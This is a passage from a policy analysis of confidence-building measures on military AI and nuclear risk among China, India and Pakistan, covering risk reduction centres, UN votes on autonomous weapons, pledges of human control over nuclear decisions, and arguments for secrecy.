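| Moderately viable | 14 | a China–India no-first-use pact; three-way nuclear dialogues; a risk reduction centre; India–Pakistan hotlines and wider pre-notification |
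| Less viable | 8 | an India–Pakistan no-first-use pact; exercises based on real crises; exchanges of liaison officers between nuclear command centres; a ban on short-range nuclear weapons |

Five of the six proposals in the top group are talks or exercises. Only the sixth, accident notifications, would oblige one government to inform another of anything. Meegoda's centre ranks in the middle. The version ranked is narrower than he wanted, covering nuclear security, radiological accidents and radiological terrorism. The only proposal specifically about AI did well, but it calls for multilateral consultations, so it supports the case for worldwide rules at least as much as the case for regional ones.

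Small changes to a proposal can greatly affect its viability. A crisis exercise is among the most viable ideas if the crisis is invented, but among the least viable if it is based on the 2019 Pulwama–Balakot crisis, when India and Pakistan bombed targets across the Line of Control. A no-first-use pact is moderately viable between China and India, which have both already made that pledge, but not between India and Pakistan, because Pakistan relies on the threat of first use to offset India's larger conventional forces.

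Chinese experts concentrated on India and Pakistan, denied that China affected the region's nuclear dynamics, and largely opposed talks among the three states, which they said would force China to take sides and to acknowledge both neighbours as nuclear-weapon states. One of them listed many things India and Pakistan should tell each other, including force levels, which China does not publish for its own arsenal. Pakistani experts also talked mostly about India and Pakistan, but they were more open to three-way talks. Indian experts objected to the focus on India and Pakistan and said that outsiders underrate the effect of China's build-up. However, one Chinese expert suggested that all three states formally declare that they keep their warheads separate from their missiles and at low alert, and another Chinese proposal was to discuss regional nuclear issues in larger forums such as the Shanghai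 Cooperation Organisation.

A consultation like this is good evidence of what governments would reject. Many of the participants had held office or served in senior military posts, so Beijing probably shares an objection that most of the Chinese experts raise. The consultation is much weaker evidence of what would work, because many of the suggestions came from one unnamed person, Saalman and Topychkanov assigned the ratings themselves, and viability is mainly about whether governments might accept a measure. A generic exercise may score well because it requires so little of them. The study also predates the 2025 conflict, which may have lowered the ranking of some India–Pakistan measures.

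### Measures designed for AI

Topychkanov's concluding chapter suggests that states could notify each other before deploying autonomous weapons and confine the weapons to agreed locations. He offers both measures as ways to help verify Kumaraguru's worldwide ban, but neighbours could adopt them without one. If India gave notice of when and where its sentinels would start work, Pakistan would be less likely to mistake their deployment for preparations to attack. Limits on location would also be easier to check than limits on autonomy, because an observer across a valley can see whether a machine is inside a forbidden strip but not how much of its behaviour a human controls.

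The same observer could use a notice of deployment to attack the machines or avoid them. At a dialogue in Istanbul in February 2025, described by Repussard and colleagues, Indian and Pakistani experts considered a full regional ban on deploying autonomous weapons and found three main obstacles. First, any text about deployments in contested territory raises the question of who owns that territory. Second, talks in Geneva have made little progress because states disagree about definitions, law and ethics. Third, the same disagreements would arise between India and Pakistan, and even more so if China took part. Agreed zones would face at least the question of ownership, but negotiators might avoid it by measuring distances from current troop positions, without prejudice to either side's claims.

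The Istanbul participants had several more modest ideas:

- The two Directors General of Military Operations could discuss worries about AI over their existing hotline.
- A separate hotline could deal with cyber threats to nuclear systems.
- The 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations could extend to cyberattacks on NC3.
- A joint working group of technical experts and policymakers could meet at Track 2 or Track 1.5 level to clear up misunderstandings about new technologies.

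They modeled the working group on the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials handled questions about compliance with arms control agreements. A survey of Indian, Pakistani and international experts before the dialogue suggests that such a group would have plenty to do. Respondents tended to see a technology as less harmful when their own country was ahead in it. AI for information warfare was the exception, because Indians and Pakistanis each thought the other side had the lead. One participant saw this as a possible basis for cooperation, since neither side would feel it was giving up an advantage.

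Other publications, including a January 2024 article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, have proposed a code of conduct for military AI and a system for reporting incidents. India had deployed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its border with Pakistan in October 2023. These systems combine cameras and sensors with feeds from radar and drones. According to the article, the two sides would have to define an AI incident before they could report one, and would then need a way to verify reports during an emergency.

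Anand and Nagaich (2026), a retired Indian major general and a colonel writing for the United Service Institution of India, a military research body in New Delhi, distinguish capability-based measures, which disclose what AI systems a state has, from behaviour-based measures, which set out how the state would act in a specific situation. A behaviour-based measure might state, for example, that a drone which loses contact with its operator will turn back and not fire. They think it may be "utopian" to expect hostile states to declare their real capabilities voluntarily, for reasons that include secrecy, companies' protection of their intellectual property, the difficulty of verifying software, and a tendency to exaggerate how well systems work. They regard behaviour-based measures as a definite possibility.

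If they are right, the 2020 proposal to open up about research projects starts with the harder kind of measure. A neighbour can also check some promises about behaviour by watching. If India promised that its drones would turn back when they lost contact, and fifty did so, its neighbours would have some reason to trust the promise even if nobody outside India had seen the code. Still, peacetime flights show little about what the software would do under attack or heavy jamming. A majority of the experts at SIPRI's 2021 workshops took a similar view of hypersonic missiles, and thought states could more realistically limit their use than their development.

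Anand and Nagaich are less consistent on disclosure than this suggests, because they also recommend that states reveal major military AI applications that could lead to autonomous warfare and escalation. They want all of these measures to be voluntary and flexible, whereas Meegoda wants law. They write about states in general and not about China or Pakistan, but their practical suggestions would fit fairly easily into a regional agreement. These include a shared glossary, named contacts for technical and diplomatic questions, and joint table-top exercises on AI crises.

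### A drone strays across the Line of Control

A hypothetical case, with invented times and distances, shows what these arrangements could do. An unarmed Indian patrol drone is flying itself along the Line of Control at night, 2.5 kilometres from the Line and at 100 kilometres an hour, when jamming cuts both its satellite navigation and its radio link. It turns the wrong way and crosses the Line a minute and a half later. At minute 3, 2.5 kilometres inside Pakistani-held territory, software attached to a Pakistani radar labels it an attack drone. At minute 6, a Pakistani battery shoots it down 7.5 kilometres inside, and the local commander asks permission to strike the place he thinks it came from. The Indian unit, which has seen only a lost signal, does not work out until minute 8 that the drone must have crossed.

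The danger is the strike that the commander has requested. Nobody has died, and the loss of one drone is minor. Suppose a Pakistani general will decide on the strike at minute 20, and a report from the Indian unit takes five minutes at each of three levels of command before it reaches New Delhi.

| Minute | With only the DGMO hotline | With risk reduction centres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The unit reports to its superiors | The unit reports to its superiors and directly to the Indian centre |
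| 12 | The report is still on its way up | A duty officer in New Delhi sends a standard form to Islamabad |
| 15 | The report is still on its way up | The Pakistani centre passes the form to air-defence headquarters |
| 20 | The general decides without word from India | The general decides with the form in front of him |
| 25 | The Indian DGMO calls his counterpart | The two DGMOs can speak, and both have the form |

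The form would list the type of drone, when and where it went missing, whether it was armed, and whether any others were missing. A DGMO who has only just heard of the incident may be unable to answer these questions when his counterpart asks, and may have to call back.

A working group of senior Indians, Pakistanis and Americans designed centres of this kind in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2004). The centres would exchange three types of message in formats agreed in advance. Special messages warn the other side about events it might misread, such as the lost drone. Clarification messages ask about events on the other side's territory. Agreement-mandated messages carry the notifications that existing agreements require. A clarification message could save time here, because a Pakistani query at minute 4 would alert India before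 the Indian unit had understood what had happened.

Almost all the gain in the table comes from rules about who may send a message, and very little from the equipment. The CSIS group thought centre staff might have authority to send non-sensitive messages themselves, but expected senior officials to decide on sensitive ones. A drone shot down over Kashmir could well count as sensitive. If the form had to go through the same three levels of command, it would leave New Delhi at minute 27 and reach Pakistani air defence at minute 30, five minutes after the telephone call. Governments would have to decide in advance to treat lost drones as routine, and practise doing so. The CSIS group proposed joint exercises with simulated events, such as a missile test that goes off course.

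Colonel Khan wanted the centres to carry no voice traffic, because tone of voice can send an unintended signal. The CSIS group made written messages the norm but thought voice and video desirable. In the drone case, facts about the aircraft are better sent on a form, while an assurance that India will not retaliate for the shooting down would carry more weight if the DGMO gave it by voice himself.

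Pakistan would still have no proof that the form was true, since India would send the same form if it had sent the drone to spy. Pakistan could check some of the form's claims afterwards, however, because the wreck would show whether the drone carried a weapon. Under the CSIS design, the centres would also keep records of every notification and support regular consultations about how the agreements are working, which a telephone line alone does not do. If India reported ten lost drones in a month, all over the same Pakistani radar, Pakistan could raise the list at a consultation.

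Sahar Khan's commentary for APLN proposes two further measures for the same few minutes. The first is a dedicated channel for drone incidents. She argues that traditional hotlines depend on people having time to work out who did what, which swarms or spoofed radar tracks may not allow. The second is a set of "pause-and-verify" rules, which would require automated air defences to get a second confirmation before adding targets during an ambiguous alert. In the example, such a rule would not save the drone, but it could stop the software from treating the next few radar tracks as part of an attack. Pakistan could adopt the rule immediately without India's agreement, but it would reassure India only if India knew about it, so the unilateral step and a shared channel would support each other.

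A missile leaves far less time. Suppose India fires one by accident and the crew realises at once. If the form takes the same four minutes to write and send and three to pass on, Pakistani commanders would hear at minute 7, with three minutes left of a ten-minute flight. On the six-minute path between New Delhi and Islamabad, the message would arrive after the missile. A telephone call might be quicker if both officers were at their desks, but neither channel can prove what kind of warhead is on board or recall the missile. Pakistan's restraint in those minutes would depend on whether it trusted its own forces to survive a hit. A centre is more useful before a launch, for notifying tests, and after an impact, when an explanation might still prevent retaliation. Even then, someone has to decide to use it. India did not contact Pakistan after accidentally firing a BrahMos cruise missile into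 the country in 2022, although hotlines existed, according to South Asian Voices' *Institutionalizing Nuclear Confidence Building Measures Between India and Pakistan*.

Both groups of designers made limited claims for the centres. Colonel Khan expected them to face "great difficulties" in a deep crisis, and the CSIS group saw only a supporting role for them once political leaders had taken over.

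### China's objection, and starting with pairs

Meegoda's three-way approach requires China's participation, but China rejects official talks among the three states. Saalman and Topychkanov propose beginning with two states at a time. They consider China–India nuclear dialogues more viable, partly because Beijing objects less to bilateral talks and partly because unofficial ones have already taken place. They think a no-first-use pact between China and India would also have to begin with unofficial (Track 2) talks, since China does not recognise India's nuclear status.

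For border incidents, bilateral agreements would work almost as well as a three-way one. India is a party to both disputed lines, so one agreement with Pakistan and another with China would cover them. India and China could use the hotlines and generals' meetings they agreed to add in 2026 to notify each other about stray drones without discussing nuclear weapons. Agreed zones also suit bilateral agreements, because India and Pakistan could keep armed autonomous machines out of a strip along the Line of Control without limiting what India deploys in Ladakh.

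Agreements between India and Pakistan alone are more promising for notification and conduct than for limits on whole types of weapon. If India gave up a weapon to reassure Pakistan, it would also lack that weapon against China. Several Indian experts told the SIPRI workshops that long-term progress on a range of CBMs was unlikely without China in nuclear talks.

Former officers and officials can do much of the drafting in Track 2 talks, including the standard form and the glossary, and can run the exercise with the invented crisis. Beijing can let Chinese experts attend without conceding anything about status. None of these people can commit their governments, though, and the Istanbul participants accepted that even an unofficial working group would need political backing.

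India and Pakistan have not built a risk reduction centre, although a finished design has existed since 2004. Colonel Khan argued for a centre in 2002, and the CSIS group submitted its design to both governments in May 2004, ahead of official talks on nuclear CBMs. South Asian Voices' *Hotline Between Command Authorities to Manage Tensions* later judged even a stripped-down centre far too ambitious for the relationship, and proposed a simpler link between the two nuclear commands. That link has not been built either, and cost can hardly be the reason, since the CSIS group estimated that a dedicated cable for text and voice would cost between $10,000 and $50,000 a year.

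## The case for worldwide rules first

India is wary of regional agreements like the one Meegoda proposes. In November 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 180 to two for a draft by Pakistan and Belarus that favoured conventional arms control among neighbouring states. India was one of the two states against (ETV Bharat, *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control*, 2026). The Indian delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, objected that the draft treated states' security concerns as if they "politely stop at their regional borders". He did not name China, but a balance of forces within South Asia would measure India against Pakistan and leave China out. India seems to object more to regional limits than to regional confidence-building measures, because the committee adopted a separate Pakistani resolution on such measures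 without a vote (Arab News, *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*).

Worldwide rules would avoid both this objection and China's. China, India and Pakistan already sit together in the First Committee, in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In these forums, China can accept the same text as India without conceding anything about India's nuclear status. Because China arms chiefly against the United States, it might also accept limits that bound the Americans. Its acceptance could make restraint easier for India, and then for Pakistan.

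The older CCW rules give some idea of what the three governments will accept. All three have joined the protocol banning blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995 before such weapons came into general use. They have also joined the protocol restricting landmines, but not the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025), India's Permanent Mission to the UN said that India had stopped making mines that detectors cannot find and had made its existing ones detectable. The mission also praised the landmine protocol for considering the defence needs of states with long borders. India will evidently change its weapons to comply with a worldwide rule if the rule leaves its army most of what it wants.

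### Votes and statements on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them under the CCW for more than a decade. India opposed the General Assembly's first resolution on them in 2023, abstained on the 2024 resolution, as its mission recorded in a statement that year, and voted for the 2025 one. The mission thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right place for the talks.

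The accommodation left the 2025 resolution weaker than some campaigners wanted. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, described it as "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it did not urgently call for negotiations. In September 2025, forty-two states had said they were ready to negotiate. India wanted the CCW's group of governmental experts to keep working by consensus, without deciding in advance whether its text would be binding.

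China has presented itself as open to a partial ban, as Saalman (2026) shows in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey. In a December 2021 paper for the CCW, China said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. In views that the UN Secretary-General published in 2024, it said that "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would require a legal instrument to prohibit them, while "acceptable" ones would require measures to reduce risk. The effect of such a ban would depend largely on which weapons count as unacceptable. A 2022 Chinese working paper listed several features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they learn in ways people did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it without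 giving up much.

Pakistan has asked for more, and called for a ban in 2013, before the CCW talks began. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) quotes its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, telling the Security Council that applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited". He also warned against AI becoming a technological monopoly. A state that expects its richer neighbour to lead in a technology has good reason to want worldwide limits on it. This doesn't make Pakistan insincere, but India will probably discount its enthusiasm as a result.

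In September 2026, 128 countries agreed a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva that November, would turn it into a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it did not. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". Press accounts of the conference do not record what China, India and Pakistan said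 there, but the outcome is very close to what India had asked for a year earlier.

### Two resolutions and three summits

The General Assembly also adopted two resolutions on AI in December 2025. One concerned military AI in general and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China and Pakistan either voted for it or missed the vote, since neither is among the ten states the United Nations lists as voting against or abstaining. India voted for it but abstained on two paragraphs because, as its Permanent Mission to the UN explained in *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025), it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, where it thinks only international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies.

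That resolution led to the first UN gathering on military AI, a three-day "informal exchange" between governments and non-governmental organisations in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States had supported the previous year's version of the resolution but opposed this one. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US delegation as warning against "a global governance regime". US opposition weakens the hope that American participation would make restraint easier for China.

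In the other resolution, 80/23, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies affirming this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, including those of China, India and Pakistan. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarise the reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Pakistan argued that the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose about them. China's reasoning resembled that of the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which all voted against. Russia, for example, thought that those states should discuss the matter among themselves first. India and Pakistan would have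 no seat in such a discussion, so the problem of status can return even when the debate starts at the UN.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are a separate series of conferences, begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. Governments can endorse the closing documents, which are not legally binding. According to Saalman, neither China nor India joined the 58 signatories of the 2023 Call to Action or the 63 countries that endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which includes human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Press reports in 2023 counted China among the signatories of the Call to Action, however, so its position may have hardened between the two summits. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the governments present endorsed the final text, and China and the United States declined. Saalman's survey compares China, India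 and the United States but does not cover Pakistan.

| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | would ban "unacceptable" ones only | voted against the UN resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, voted for it in 2025 | wants a ban on applications without meaningful human control |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | neither opposed nor abstained | in favour, except for two paragraphs | neither opposed nor abstained |
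| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | abstained | abstained | abstained |
| REAIM texts, 2023 and 2024 | neither, according to Saalman; press reports differ on 2023 | neither | outside Saalman's survey |
| Human decision on nuclear use | affirmed with the United States in 2024 | stated at the UN in 2025 and 2026 | general call for human control of AI in 2025 |

The three governments are most alike on nuclear command, where they all declined to support the rule. They have moved further on conventional weapons, and India has moved the most.

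### What a pledge of human control covers

In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saalman traces this to talks on AI between the two governments that May, and treats the statement as the first time China officially applied its AI principles to nuclear weapons. A year later, China's white paper on arms control repeated the general wording of 2021, that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", and did not single out nuclear weapons. Its official English version also introduced a new term, "human primacy".

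Saalman reads this as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and may change. The new wording could also be stronger than the old, since "all relevant weapons systems" ought to include nuclear ones and would extend human control beyond the moment of decision. But China has not said which systems are relevant. A white paper covering all arms control might naturally use general language, and China has not withdrawn the 2024 statement. An Indian official could not tell from the two texts whether China had dropped a commitment or a drafter had preferred an older phrase.

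India has made an equivalent statement on its own. Its Permanent Mission to the UN, explaining India's abstention on resolution 80/23, said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (*India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster*, 2025). Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated this at the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026, as Ballawar notes in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026). It is less clear whether Pakistan has said the same. Asif's call at the Security Council for a general prohibition would cover a machine that launched nuclear weapons, but he did not mention nuclear weapons or describe Pakistan's own practice.

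India's pledge is compatible with its abstention because the resolution went further than the pledge. For example, software might label a flash detected by satellite as a missile launch with 95 per cent confidence, and a second program might rank three possible responses. If the prime minister has four minutes to choose and picks the top-ranked response, a human has taken the decision, as India promised, but the resolution would also require human control and oversight of both programs. The United States made a more demanding pledge than India's in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use.

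Experts call a person "in the loop" if the system cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. Governments may use "human control" to mean either. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions that includes. They suggest that nuclear-armed states work out how human oversight would apply to each nuclear-related function, and identify which features of AI systems the states find destabilising.

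Ballawar argues that India abstained because it wants rules that apply equally to states inside and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This fits India's diplomacy elsewhere, but India's mission gave other reasons. It said that the subject was complex and its concepts lacked a common interpretation, that AI could have positive effects in nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. If those are the real reasons, a fairer process would not be enough to win India's vote. The text would also have to allow for AI in nuclear command.

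### The case for a ban, and its critics

Kumaraguru argued in the 2020 volume that states should ban lethal autonomous weapons before anyone deploys them, and this position has gained supporters since. Some treaty advocates, including Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would ban only autonomous weapons that target people, that humans cannot meaningfully control, or whose effects are unpredictable, and would restrict the rest.

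Much of their case rests on the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. It is hard to see how that person could weigh the harm to civilians, and it may be unclear who is responsible if the strike is unlawful. The UN human rights office has also warned that weapons of this kind could reach armed groups unless states prohibit those that target people. That risk is especially relevant to India and Pakistan, whose crises have repeatedly begun with attacks by militants.

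Topychkanov replied to Kumaraguru that states had never limited a nuclear technology while it was still in research. The laser protocol is a fair counterexample for conventional weapons, but autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon and is no longer only in research. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, has been on sale since the 1990s, and both China and India have bought it. It picks its own target without needing machine learning, so a ban on autonomous weapons could cover old systems with no AI.

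Worldwide rules on autonomous weapons, even if they succeeded completely, would also leave out most of the dangers that connect AI with nuclear war in the region. Software that locates Pakistani missile launchers isn't a weapon. Neither is a program that mistakes a flock of birds for a cruise missile and alerts an officer, because the officer is the one who fires. Resolution 80/23 does cover the second case if the alert goes to a nuclear command, but it is the one resolution that none of the three states would support.

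Compliance is harder to check for military AI than for mines. An inspector can test whether a detector finds a mine, but two drones may look identical and differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve the shot. Anews notes that public information often does not show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

A moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons while states negotiate would be quicker than a treaty, but India distrusts moratoria. In 2025 its mission rejected a call to halt the production of fissile material, describing such moratoria as "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", and said it preferred a binding, verifiable treaty. In the same statement, it said that India continues its own voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. The difference may be that other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. They could not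 detect a software update this way, so by India's reasoning a moratorium on autonomous weapons would be a poor substitute for a treaty.

Choosing a forum is just as difficult. Inside the CCW, a single government can block a treaty. A majority of states could negotiate one elsewhere, as the sponsors of the landmine ban did, but India insists on the CCW, and none of the three countries has joined the landmine treaty. Advocates of a ban argue that such treaties can influence states that stay outside them. India says it supports the vision of a world without anti-personnel mines, although it abstains on the treaty's annual resolution.

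### What the neighbours learned

The three states have told each other very little in these forums that they did not already know. Saalman records that India announced in January 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. India's 2025 pledge applied the same principle to AI. Pakistan could have inferred this, and hardly any government, peaceful or hostile, would say the opposite in New York. Such a pledge therefore belongs in the top row of the table in the earlier Bayes example, where a statement does not change anyone's beliefs.

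The explanations of votes are more revealing than the pledges. India volunteered that AI might improve nuclear command, which suggests that it wants to keep that option. Pakistan, in complaining about differences in disclosure practices, warned that it does not intend to follow someone else's standard of openness. The neighbours can learn about intentions from these remarks, which a government has less reason to make for show, but the remarks contain no facts about what either state has built. In its submission to the Secretary-General on military AI, Pakistan mentioned command and control and decision support among the uses armed forces are finding for the technology, but did not say there which of them were its own.

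Saalman found that technical journals, trade reports and the press provide more even and comparable information about AI in nuclear-related systems than official statements do. These sources show, for example, that AI is used in producing India's nuclear-capable Agni missiles, while a 2022 Indian defence ministry report on AI products did not contain the word "nuclear". Because official declarations contain so little, she suggests basing confidence-building measures on what the systems do.

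The UN talks have produced a definition of autonomous weapons that 128 governments have accepted. Neither unilateral openness nor Track 2 meetings could have supplied one, and Meegoda and the experts in Istanbul had both found the lack of one an obstacle. India and Pakistan could now use wording that neither imposed on the other, for instance in a promise to give notice before deploying armed autonomous machines near the Line of Control. The definition would not help with unarmed patrol drones that stray across the Line, or with radar software that mistakes such a drone for an attack.

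## The case for secrecy, and the case for settling disputes first

China, India and Pakistan tell the UN little about their forces, partly because each thinks that secrecy protects it from a stronger rival. Anyone who proposes publishing research on military AI has to answer that reasoning, and also has to answer sceptics who do not mind openness but expect little from it. In their view, governments that are at odds over territory and terrorism will distrust each other's documents and hotline messages regardless of their content, so the politics must change first.

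### China's openness about intentions

China argues that a state should be open about what it means to do with nuclear weapons, but need not publish how many it has or where they are. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, states that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in present conditions, and that the no-first-use pledge is the most practical form of it. It holds that each state should decide for itself what else to publish.

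The argument depends on relative size. At a meeting of Non-Proliferation Treaty members in May 2025, China opposed a standard reporting template for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, arguing that identical duties would strengthen some of them and make others less secure. The American delegate had just mentioned that Washington had disclosed its warhead numbers twice in four years. China replied that it did not have "over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025).

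A small force has more to lose from publishing its total than a large one. Suppose an attacker has located 60 missile launchers. If the owner has published a total of 60, the attacker can hope to destroy the whole force at once. If the attacker knows only that the total is between 60 and 80, with every number equally likely, it should expect ten unfound launchers, and the chance that it has found them all is one in 21. One surviving launcher might destroy a city, so this doubt protects even the 60 launchers the attacker has found. A state with a thousand launchers risks much less by publishing its total, because no attacker could expect to find nearly all of them.

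On this reasoning, secrecy is part of a defensive posture. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Rust (2025) suggests that a sudden end to Chinese secrecy could be a bad sign, because it might mean that China was giving up that posture. He adds that China has seen most risk reduction measures as counterproductive because it has already promised not to strike first, so the measures would mainly make its retaliatory force easier to destroy. But Rust also cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who argues that a more secure arsenal may make China more willing to discuss risk reduction. If so, the build-up that worries India could eventually make talks with China easier.

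China and the United States have long differed on arms control. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, contrasts China's preference for declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-control with the American preference for numerical limits, verification and operational transparency. SIPRI's 2020 proposal, which follows a Euro-Atlantic model and focuses on research projects, therefore calls for the kind of openness China values least. The behaviour-based measures that Anand and Nagaich prefer would suit China better.

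India can't do much with declarations of intent, though, because a hostile China would make the same ones. Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* criticises the white paper for avoiding commitments on transparency and numerical limits. China also shows its capabilities when it chooses to. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) warns that "inappropriate transparency" can undermine stability. The same document counts as transparency a September 2025 parade where China displayed its land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time, and a visit by diplomats from nearly 20 countries to an abandoned, unfinished nuclear plant in Chongqing. China used the parade to show strength and the visit to show restraint, but neither revealed to India how many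 missiles China has ready.

### Pakistan's ambiguity and India's two audiences

Pakistan's reasons for secrecy have more to do with armies than with warhead totals. It keeps the conditions for nuclear use vague to make up for India's larger conventional forces. If Pakistan announced that it would use nuclear weapons once Indian troops advanced 50 kilometres, India could plan to stop at 40. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if it lost a large part of its territory or forces, or if it faced economic strangulation or political destabilisation. He named no distances or numbers, so India learned what kinds of action to avoid but not how far it could safely go.

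One Pakistani expert at the SIPRI workshops wanted more openness about nuclear postures, but told Saalman and Topychkanov that India and Pakistan would have to trust each other more first. In the 2020 proposal, by contrast, openness helps to create that trust.

Pakistan is less patient with India's ambiguity. Arab News (2026) reports a London speech by Mazhar Jamil, a retired lieutenant general who advises Pakistan's National Command Authority. He called India's no-first-use policy "just a diplomatic ruse" and cited as proof SIPRI's estimate that India may have put warheads on a submarine. But constant submarine patrols are also the standard way to make retaliation certain, which a state that truly meant not to strike first would want. India does not publish how many warheads its submarines carry, and Pakistani planners assume the worse interpretation.

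India's government has given little explanation for its secrecy. Indian experts at the SIPRI workshops gave China as a reason, and several said that its military modernisation stood in the way of any meaningful agreement on keeping warheads off alert and apart from their missiles. China's arsenal is more than three times the size of India's, so Indian planners have to worry about how many of their warheads would survive a Chinese attack. Disclosure detailed enough to reassure Pakistan would help China estimate that number. An honest Indian report on military AI might also do harm by revealing how far India is behind China and ahead of Pakistan.

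At the workshops, an Indian expert wanted Russia and the United States to make deeper cuts before other countries did much more on transparency. China makes the same argument about disarmament. India waits for China to move first, and Pakistan waits for India. Each government argues as the weaker side, though China is stronger than India, and India is stronger than Pakistan. Chinese secrecy may be aimed at the Pentagon, but it also keeps India from knowing how many missiles are in the new silos.

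### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

The most developed theory of why states refuse to be open comes from two American political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive for both sides, so most rivals would gain from an agreement to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove the fear of cheating, which people usually blame for the lack of agreements, by letting the other side inspect. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

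In their model, one state can secretly build a weapon and the other can monitor for cheating. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a secret programme costs 0.1, has a 40 per cent chance of success and would be worth 4 if it succeeded. The expected gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.1, or 1.5. Suppose the agreement is worth 2 to the cheat, who loses that if the programme is discovered. This happens if the programme succeeds, because a finished weapon is hard to miss, or if the other side detects the attempt first. With a chance of detection d, the expected loss is 2 × (0.4 + 0.6d). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once d reaches about 58 per cent. If the weapon were worth only 2, the expected gain would be 0.7 and the expected loss at least 0.8, so the agreement would hold without monitoring. This sketch leaves out the full model's discounting of future payoffs.

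Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under their security requirement, it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build more weapons of its own, than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements. If satellites and spies already reveal enough to deter cheating, neither side has to open anything to inspection.

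They test this on three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors, and the United States took this as evidence of guilt. Relying on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared inspections would put his life at risk, because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. They say the evidence contradicts the more familiar explanation, that Iraq wanted Iran to think it still had the weapons. Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France might then have doubted its promise of help against Germany. A government may thus refuse inspections even when it has no banned weapons, or because it has too few legal ones, and its neighbours may still assume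 that it is hiding weapons.

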